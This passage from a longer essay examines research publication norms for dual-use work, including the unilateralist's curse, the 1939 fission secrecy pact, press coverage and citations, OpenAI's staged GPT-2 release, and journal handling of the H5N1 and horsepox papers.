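| Number of groups | Chance that at least one wrongly releases | Error rate needed to keep that chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% |

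The groups may judge the risk correctly on average, but the most optimistic group decides the outcome. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The formula gives too high a risk when groups share information and therefore make similar errors. If they all made identical errors, adding more groups would not raise the chance of a wrongful release above p. But a shared error can mislead every group at once. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought an atomic bomb was probably many years away. They were thinking of a device containing tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating out enough of its rare fissionable form, uranium-235, for a bomb.

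Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups pool their evidence and reasoning, although sharing the details may itself spread the dangerous information. They also suggest that a group that cannot consult the others discount its own estimate by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else thought it a mistake. In one of their examples, the true values of possible releases average zero, and both the true values and the errors in the groups' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A lone group should then release whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of two groups should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require one above 1.

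Another remedy is for a group to keep its own opinion but defer to existing laws and customs, or to a majority vote among those able to release. If a vote is impossible, it can follow its best guess at how the majority would vote. If five groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring release, a majority would do so less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas at least one group acting alone would do so 41 per cent of the time. Fermi deferred to a majority in March 1939 without changing his mind. But the Paris group had no part in that decision, and a rule that binds only one laboratory or country does not stop others from releasing.

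In 1974, American microbiologists reached a wider agreement to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar in California could settle safety guidelines the following year. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote in such cases. People who would suffer the harm may deserve a vote even if they could not release anything themselves, while a group that intends to ignore the result perhaps does not.

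The curse also works in reverse when every party must consent. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful paper, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the paper has a 65 per cent chance of being blocked. Even informal consultation can draw in more people. In March 1946 Tate asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether to publish the withheld papers. Condon thought further delay would harm research but suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman saw no legal duty to consult anyone but advised Tate to ask yet another official. None refused, and many of the papers appeared within weeks.

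A norm of deference could also suppress useful dissent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that Daniel Ellsberg, had he followed their principle, might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that social pressure and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone. It adds that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are already widely understood. The danger of fission was not widely understood in early 1939, when most of the leading physicists Szilard approached doubted that a bomb was feasible.

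In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects can usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to catch such problems. He therefore expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Fission met all three descriptions in 1939, and no one could have withdrawn the French estimate once it was in circulation.

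### Disagreement or distrust?

The model fits the 1939 episode, in which the team most willing to publish decided the matter for everyone, but it explains less well why that team was in Paris. The French thought a bomb unlikely, but that alone cannot account for their refusal, because Fermi and Bohr thought so too and both agreed to hold back. The French also had discoveries and funding to protect, and they had less reason to trust the people proposing the pact.

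Bostrom and colleagues leave such motives out, but a rough calculation shows what difference self-interest makes. Suppose that a laboratory loses credit worth C if it stays silent and another laboratory publishes. Its silence prevents harm H only if all the others stay silent too. Let q be the chance that at least one of the others publishes, and s, as before, the share of harm to others that the laboratory feels. Leaving aside the benefits of publication, it will stay silent if

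s(1 − q)H > qC.

In an example with s = 0.1, H = 100 and C = 10, again in invented units, the laboratory faces five others and thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one will publish, q, is then 41 per cent. Staying silent prevents expected harm that the laboratory values at 5.9, with an expected loss of 4.1 in credit, so it stays silent. With ten others, q rises to 65 per cent, the value of silence falls to 3.5 and the expected loss rises to 6.5, so the laboratory publishes even though its view of the danger is unchanged. If a certified date reduced the credit at stake from 10 to 4, the expected loss would fall to 2.6 and the laboratory would stay silent even with ten others.

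Weisskopf's plan offered the French that kind of protection, but it probably would not have solved their funding problem, because potential backers would not have seen results that a journal was holding in confidence. It also gave the French no way to check that other laboratories were complying.

The war changed physicists' motives and their trust in one another. American and British physicists now had a common enemy, and because European laboratories had stopped publishing, an American who waited was less likely to lose credit to a rival abroad. Breit could also write to editors as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee, whereas Szilard had no post or official backing in 1939. The carbon measurement and Turner's prediction had added to the evidence of danger, but Lawrence attributed his change of mind to the war. Breit also did not have to persuade Joliot, because French scientists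 had been withholding their fission results since the previous autumn.

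## Press coverage as a reward, and the case of GPT-2

Press reports helped defeat the pact of 1939, but researchers usually have reason to welcome them. Coverage brings public attention, and some evidence suggests it also brings citations. Both add to the private gain, G. The prospect of coverage also tempts researchers to promote or exaggerate a result. In 2019, critics accused the AI laboratory OpenAI of winning coverage by announcing a language model called GPT-2 and declining to release it.

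### What coverage is worth to a researcher

Dunwoody's *Research on Reporting*, a column for science writers, describes two university teams that had each implanted parts of the human immune system in mice. Two journals had scheduled their papers a week or two apart, so the teams would share credit for being first. The team due to publish second still persuaded its editor to break the journal's embargo, which barred anyone from reporting on the paper before a set date, so that news stories about the rival team would also mention the second team's success.

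The best-known evidence that coverage also brings scientific credit comes from a study that made use of a newspaper strike. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues compared 1979 *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that *The New York Times* had covered with articles of the same type, from the same issues, that it had not. UCSD (1991) announced that the covered articles received 73 per cent more citations in the first year and stayed ahead for ten years. When the team counted only citations in five leading journals, the gap was 93 per cent.

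A strike in 1978 helps test whether covered articles were cited more simply because reporters picked the better papers. The *Times* did not reach its readers for 12 weeks, but its staff kept producing a reduced edition for the record, and reporters kept choosing medical articles for it. The articles they chose received no more citations than the ones they passed over. Phillips told the university's press office that this disproved the idea that the *Times* merely picked winners. That claim is too strong, because reporters can have chosen only a few articles from one journal in 12 weeks, and a real difference could go undetected in so small a group. The result still makes it harder to attribute all the extra citations to merit.

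If the effect is real, a paper that misses such coverage gets about 42 per cent fewer first-year citations (0.73/1.73) than it would have with it. Hill and Stein's scooped teams got 21 per cent fewer over five years. A researcher who releases a newsworthy result quietly, to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous idea, may therefore lose more credit than one who is scooped.

Few papers would lose that much by avoiding the press. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, matched 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 with records of media mentions and found that mainstream outlets had covered 3.3 per cent of them. For an average paper, the expected loss would be 3.3 per cent of 42 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent. Danger is newsworthy, though, so a dual-use result probably has a much better chance of coverage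 than average. If that chance were one in two, the expected loss would be 21 per cent.

Press coverage also goes disproportionately to people who already have prestige. The 50 top-ranked universities produced 21 per cent of the papers and received 31 per cent of the citations but 43 per cent of the mainstream coverage. A university's rank still predicted coverage after Yang and colleagues adjusted for a paper's citations and novelty.

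### Social media and AI papers

Far more papers get mentioned on Twitter, now X. Yang and colleagues found that 27.5 per cent of the papers in their sample had been mentioned in tweets. It is less clear whether tweeting about a paper increases its citations, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers study the question.

For AI, the main evidence is observational. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that post new papers to large audiences. They paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing. Papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their pairs. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Conference reviewers had scored the shared and unshared papers about equally, which suggests the accounts were not just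 picking better work.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by 11 life scientists who had an average of about 15,000 followers each. Every month for ten months, each scientist tweeted one randomly chosen paper from a journal in their field and left four others from the same journal untweeted as controls. On the day of the tweet, the tweeted papers had nearly four times as many downloads as the controls. Three years later, they had 7 per cent more citations in one database and 12 per cent more in another, but chance could explain either difference.

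Two smaller trials had similar results. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, promoted papers averaged 5.35 citations after two years and the others 7.09, a difference that could also be due to chance. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, which covers 162 papers, promotion raised a score of online attention, but the median was one citation in both groups. Branch and colleagues also describe a much heavier campaign for 24 papers on headache, with press releases, graphics and posts on several platforms. Citations rose by 11 to 19 per cent, depending on the database.

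AI may be different, since thousands of new papers compete for attention and many researchers may rely on a few accounts to choose for them. But the two curators may have been good at spotting papers that would have become popular anyway, which review scores would not reveal. Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for such hidden differences and still found an effect, though a smaller one. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which curators share randomly chosen AI papers, which would settle the question.

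Publicity in AI also comes quickly. Half of the shared papers appeared on the two accounts within a day of being posted as preprints, and 95 per cent within a week. Outsiders therefore have almost no time to assess a paper's potential for harm before it reaches a large audience.

### How coverage distorts research

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) traced much of the exaggeration in health news to scientists' own universities, although scientists often blame journalists for it. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article by giving readers stronger advice, turning a correlation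 into a cause, or applying animal results to people.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the earlier study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table compares the two studies.

| Exaggeration | Releases from | Share of releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated: after an exaggerated release / after other releases | Releases that got news coverage: exaggerated / others |
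|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% / 17% | 59% / 52% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% / 60% | 57% / 45% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% / 18% | 57% / 50% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% / 16% | 57% / 56% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% / 10% | 50% / 43% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% / 9% | 44% / 35% |

The link between releases and news held up for causal claims and animal research but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of advice was the reason. Under that definition, a press officer who adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate is exaggerating if the journal article didn't include one.

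Neither study found a statistically significant gain in coverage from exaggerating. However, exaggerated releases were covered more often in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and a Dutch study of 129 releases found that they were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so exaggeration may bring a modest reward. Sumner and colleagues suggest that press offices inflate claims because they assume it greatly increases coverage. Structural biologists similarly overestimate the harm of being scooped. The Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings* reports that the physician Ben Goldacre wanted to deter exaggeration by having journals treat a press release as part of the publication and print criticism of it.

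The language of machine learning abstracts has also become more promotional. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted words that stress qualities such as importance and novelty in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, faster than in other sciences. They did not check whether the papers' results supported these words, so some of the increase may be deserved.

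All the British comparisons depend on a published article that a critic can read alongside the press release. When a laboratory announces a system but keeps it private, outsiders have much less to check the announcement against, so they cannot easily tell whether the laboratory has exaggerated the system's abilities or dangers.

### How withholding GPT-2 became the story

OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Given an opening line about a stolen shipment of nuclear material, GPT-2 could write a plausible news report that quoted a fictitious US energy secretary. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training code and the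 data because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

The Next Web reports that OpenAI told selected reporters about GPT-2 before the public, in an email under embargo, a common practice that made the stories appear on the same day. About half the email concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they were not certain the model was safe, but did not know it to be dangerous, and that they were mainly worried about text generators as a class. The headlines combined the two subjects, and people read about an AI too dangerous to release. One headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." Even in August, MIT Technology Review mentioned the danger in the title of an article, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

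GPT-2 was a modest technical advance, mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published some months earlier. According to The Next Web, an accurate headline would have announced an improved text generator. OpenAI gave reporters a more exciting story by withholding the model.

GPT-3 was received very differently. The essay *Scaling hypothesis* recalls that OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post or media campaign, and that researchers showed remarkably little interest, although the model was 117 times larger than GPT-2. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much coverage GPT-2 gained just from being withheld, but they suggest that a model's power did not determine how much attention its announcement received.

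### The charge of a publicity stunt

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had sought the attention. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen results from the large model but no researcher he knew had. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, said in effect that fake news about AI worried her more than fake news written by AI. In his post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton mocked a "puffy press release" for ordinary research.

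The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, made the most detailed case. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how it had done so. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without a proper risk assessment, and academics who might have tested the claims could not get the model. EFF also feared that if a respected laboratory could cite danger as a reason not to share its work, others might do the same. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep code and data to themselves, and the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to share.

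EFF rejected the term "responsible disclosure" as well. In computer security, the term means telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing it once a fix is ready. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model.

OpenAI said it wanted to test a norm. Jack Clark, its policy director, wrote that OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today" but believed that AI researchers would eventually have to decide how to publish risky work. He promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. An outside supporter argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable approach.

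In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) defended part of the decision. Howard was a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai and had helped to develop the methods behind such models. He thought academics who saw nothing new had missed the point, because ordinary people were astonished, and showing that something is possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology. His earlier warnings about misuse had attracted little notice until OpenAI demonstrated the danger.

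Howard then estimated how long OpenAI had delayed others from building a similar model. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors. Renting them for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the time this would give people to prepare. But a government that wants to influence an election can afford $100,000 far more easily than the volunteers and small organisations that might build defences, and Howard ended up undecided.

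On his estimate, as in Commey's model, withholding would mostly stop casual misuse, and it would also cost the defenders something.

OpenAI's later conduct is evidence that it wanted more than attention. It reported back after six months as promised, gave outside researchers access to the full model and eventually released it. However, the embargoed email and the order in which it informed people support the critics. OpenAI could have been motivated by both caution and publicity, and it would have gained from the coverage whichever motive was stronger, so its willingness to hold back is weak evidence of how large it believed H to be.

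One remedy would give the laboratory less say in who gets early access to a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" make that decision. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. A board could also have given academics access to GPT-2 before reporters.

### Others with the same choice

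GPT-2's paper explained enough for others to build their own version. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Any one of them could have ended OpenAI's experiment in withholding the model by releasing its own, much as the Paris team ended the attempt to keep fission research secret by publishing in 1939.

Several organizations limited what they released. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, released a conversational demonstration based on the smaller models but chose not to release the large one. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that writes news articles, and at first kept its largest versions private while they studied how to detect its output. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator, noting that this matched the public versions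 of Grover and GPT-2. The company seems to have treated what others had released as a limit, much as Bostrom and colleagues would recommend.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to try to replicate GPT-2. He first intended to publish it, but after long discussions with people who disagreed, he announced that he would not and thanked them for changing his mind. He was mainly concerned about the precedent, because developers would need accepted safety norms before somebody built something truly dangerous. His model turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's, which reduced the immediate risk. But in *Addendum*, his note on the model's quality, he wrote that others might still use it to create a better one, and that releasing it "would undermine my overall message either way".

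As an unknown student with a model that established laboratories were keeping to themselves, Leahy had much to gain from publishing it. His announcement brought him some attention, so he also gained something from restraint.

Two recent Brown University graduates, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, did publish their replication in August. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for recognising text written by such models. Cohen was considering the effects of this particular model, while Leahy was concerned with the example he would set for the next developer.

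### What nine months of staged release produced

In February, OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the full GPT-2 model. In May it decided to release the model in stages and watch for misuse between versions. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse led it to reconsider.

| 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
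|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The last column comes from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found the output of different versions. Increasing the model from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. In its November announcement, OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason for releasing the full model. Without the intermediate versions, OpenAI would have had less basis for predicting how much the last increase in size would add.

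Other findings were less reassuring. In an earlier Cornell test, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples for the test, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

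Detection remained difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate for practical use. If one article in 100 were machine-written, a detector that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would rightly flag 95 of every 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore have been written by people. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in 11 would have been.

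OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This was only weak evidence about the full model, because the public did not yet have it and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for less than three months. A developer also cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

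It is also unclear what would have stopped the release. In its August announcement, OpenAI named misuse and partners' findings as possible reasons to stop but set no threshold for either. Middlebury's finding did not change the plan. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing the process partly to give the field a full example of a staged release.

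Judged only by the delay it caused, the restraint achieved something, but the delay was shorter than nine months. Cohen and Gokaslan published their model about six months after the announcement, so if it was as good as the original, OpenAI's last three months of withholding protected very little. Six months is still longer than the couple of months Howard had given as a minimum. The other groups' voluntary restraint probably explains part of the difference.

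A staged release also fails if the model's weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through hosted access in 2022. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Evaluating a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, so the leak left little time for it.

### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

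Opinions of GPT-2's staged release in August 2019 depended on whether people were judging the model or the precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had done little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but she expected future developers to see it as an option. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

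OpenAI later described that example differently. In a March 2025 safety document, it presented GPT-2 as a system it had treated with more caution than its apparent power called for. It linked that caution to its former view that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, publicly objected that nothing in the decision had depended on expecting a leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the approach it still claimed to follow. He conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but denied that anyone could have known this in February 2019. He also worried that OpenAI's new account would put the burden of proof on whoever urges caution.

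Brundage is right that a good outcome does not show the caution was excessive. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 10 per cent, it should have expected none nine times out of ten. For the same reason, the absence of serious misuse does not show that withholding the model prevented any harm. The episode offers firmer evidence about incentives, because OpenAI became much better known for holding back its best model for nine months.

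## Journals and conferences as gatekeepers of credit

Most academics depend on journals and conferences for much of their credit. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) lists jobs, tenure, grants, citations and prestige as benefits of formal publication for AI researchers. Because an editor can reject a paper, they can also set conditions for accepting it. For example, they can ask researchers to cut a dangerous detail, add a discussion of misuse or delay publication. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its own website, so no editor could ask for changes first.

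How much an editor can ask depends on where else the author could publish. Suppose a paper would bring its author credit worth J in this journal and A in the best alternative, and that meeting the editor's demand would cost the author c. Leaving conscience aside, the author will comply if

J − c > A.

The editor can therefore secure changes that lower the paper's value to its author by up to J − A. Suppose a paper is worth 10 to its author in a leading journal (J) and 7 in the best alternative (A). The author would accept a cut that lowers this value by 2, but not one that lowers it by 4. If every journal of similar standing made the same demand, the best outlet without it might be worth only 4, and the author would accept either cut.

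Preprints give editors less leverage over authors, who keep the credit a preprint has earned even if every journal rejects the paper. A preprint also makes the dangerous details public, after which an editor can still penalise the author but can't prevent the harm.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 dispute tested how far editors and officials could control a finished paper. Two teams funded by the US government had altered the virus so it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*.

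Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before either journal had published anything. Press reports followed, and by the end of the year the work had become a public controversy. Anyone who read the news could learn that such a virus was possible and who had made it, so the only information left to protect was the details others would need to repeat the work.

According to Ehrlich (2014) in *H5N1*, White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the US health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge, sat on this board, which the government had set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the experiments.

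*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members supported the recommendation. It had no legal force, but the authors and both journals agreed to it. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Soon afterwards, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days and later extended the pause.

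The two teams probably lost less credit by complying than researchers usually lose when publication is delayed. News reports had already linked them with the discovery, and because the board was reviewing both papers, neither team gave the other a lead by cooperating.

The agreement lasted about three months. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, with more information about how the altered viruses spread. At the end of March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

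The board's stated reason was that the research now seemed less dangerous than it had at first. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp another reason. The board had found no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. If new evidence changed the board's assessment, the review worked as it should, but if nobody could administer the restriction, the board might have had to recommend publication even for a more dangerous paper. The 12 to 6 vote suggests that a third of the voting members still had doubts about Fouchier's paper.

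Ehrlich thinks the review came much too late. The experiments fell within categories that a 2004 National Research Council report had marked for special scrutiny, yet the board did not see the work until the manuscripts were finished. It then spent hundreds of hours on two papers. She also objects to the funding agency's role, because its director took part in the board's discussions as a non-voting member. An agency has a stake in publicising research it considered important enough to fund, so she would limit its part in discussing that research.

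### Why redaction had no workable legal route

A US presidential directive from 1985 allows scientists to publish the results of fundamental research freely unless the government classifies them. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the advisory board, explain in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that this left officials with no option between open publication and classification. Officials could not realistically classify the flu papers because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The microbiologist Ron Atlas pointed out to Holtcamp that the United States also cannot classify foreign research, and Fouchier worked in the Netherlands.

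Export controls, which restrict what people may send abroad, were the main exception. The Dutch government invoked European export rules before the board reviewed the revised manuscripts. But such rules differ between countries, and they don't provide a way to decide which scientists should receive withheld details.

A journal can still withhold details on its own authority, as the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did in 2013 with the genetic sequence of a newly reported toxin. In 2012, the harder problem was handling the withheld material afterwards. Flu researchers wanted it for surveillance and vaccine work, so somebody had to hold it, check applicants from many countries and answer for mistakes. The authors and editors had agreed to the cuts on the assumption that the government would do this.

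### How many journals have a policy

Few journals had planned for dual-use papers. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues sent a survey to 400 randomly chosen life sciences journals. Holtcamp reports that 155 replied and that only 12 of them (7.7 per cent) had a written policy on such papers. About nine had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

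More than 60 per cent of the journals did not reply. Those with a policy may have been more willing to answer, in which case the true share with a policy was even lower. A journal that almost never receives dangerous work has little reason to write a policy, so a low share would be more worrying among virology journals than across the life sciences as a whole.

Even editors who recognise a problem may be unable to judge it. When the *Journal of Virology* published a paper on a mousepox strain that could kill normally resistant mice, neither the authors nor the editors could see classified information about smallpox that might have helped them judge whether the technique posed a danger to people.

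Editors also have reasons to publish. Imperiale and Casadevall found that editors have almost always published papers on experiments that might make a virus more dangerous in full. They usually ask for more detail on safety and often add an editorial about the work's scientific value. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish an analysis of how an attacker might poison the milk supply. The journal published it, arguing that the public should know of the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer. An important paper also brings a journal citations and attention, while others bear most of any harm, so an editor may face much the same imbalance as an author.

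Screening need not take much of an editor's time. In one study that Holtcamp describes, reviewers flagged 2.9 per cent of 3,444 progress reports to the US National Institutes of Health as having dual-use potential. In another, they flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 laboratory registrations as possibly of more serious concern, then cleared them all on closer examination. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University and a critic of the flu experiments, argued that such small numbers undermine the claim that oversight would halt science.

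Some journals have since adopted procedures for reviewing dual-use papers. The American Society for Microbiology's journals have a set process and can consult many safety specialists. *Environmental Health Perspectives* has told authors since 2010 that it will seek expert advice if a paper raises concern. Imperiale and Casadevall wanted a national board to help journals make these decisions, but noted in 2018 that none existed.

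Reviewing manuscripts before submission was not yet standard practice in 2026. In *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, Zhang (2026) urges institutions and journals to review high-consequence manuscripts before they are formally submitted. The proposed national programme would introduce such safeguards only in its last stage, after three years or more. Zhang acknowledges that the case for them rests mainly on the author's synthesis rather than direct evidence.

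### Authors can go elsewhere

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Canadian researchers who had synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Two other journals, including *Science*, had already turned it down. Partnership on AI notes that microbiologists had raised significant concerns that the information could help someone bring back smallpox. The two rejections did not prevent publication, though those editors may have turned the paper down for reasons other than safety.

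Repeated submission makes a single journal's caution much less effective. If publishing a paper would do net harm but each journal has a 20 per cent chance of accepting it, an author who tries five journals has a 67 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the journals decide independently. The same calculation applies to five laboratories that can each publish alone, except that here it takes only one author who keeps submitting.

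Editors could reduce that chance by telling one another about refusals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests keeping a record of papers that reviewers rejected because of their risks. The record would probably have to be confidential, because a public one would draw attention to the work that editors wanted to keep quiet.

Preprint servers have even less to bargain with than journals. An author gains little by using one server rather than another, and can move to a more permissive one at almost no cost. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, cite an analysis in which 68 per cent of servers screened papers in some way before posting them. They then compared the published policies of three major servers:

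| Server | Screening for dangerous work, as of 2022 |
|---|---|
| medRxiv | Checks for material that could endanger the public, including dual-use studies; declined work on potential pandemic pathogens in the past but began accepting work on the COVID-19 virus |
| bioRxiv | Checks for health and biosecurity risks but gives no public definition of them |
| arXiv | Moderates submissions but mentions neither dual use nor security |

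Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv refused over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. They propose that when one server flags a paper, the others decline to post it until it has passed peer review. Such an agreement would need few participants, because there are far fewer large preprint servers than journals. But authors could still post the paper on a personal website or publish it in one of the journals that accept almost anything for a fee. Smith and Sandbrink therefore expect that funders and institutions would have to steer researchers towards servers with proper checks.

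### Reviewing the plan instead of the paper

By the time an editor sees a manuscript, the authors have spent their money and perhaps years of their careers on the work, and several people may already have copies. A refusal at this stage is a serious loss for the authors and may protect very little. If a reviewer questions an experiment while it is still being planned, the researchers can change it easily.

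Funders can impose conditions before a study begins, and journals can also take part at that stage through registered reports. Reviewers assess the study's introduction and methods. If they approve, the journal guarantees to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the findings reasonably. Smith and Sandbrink suggest adding a biosecurity specialist to this first review when a plan looks risky. The specialist could recommend safer methods or advise against doing the study.

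When a journal promises publication in return for early scrutiny, the researcher has less reason to hurry the work. This format suits studies that test a fixed hypothesis, but risky biology is more often exploratory. Researchers who set out to develop a tool or see what a virus can do may be unable to describe in advance the result that would worry a reviewer.

### What AI researchers said they would accept

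Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed AI researchers about publication while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they contacted 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

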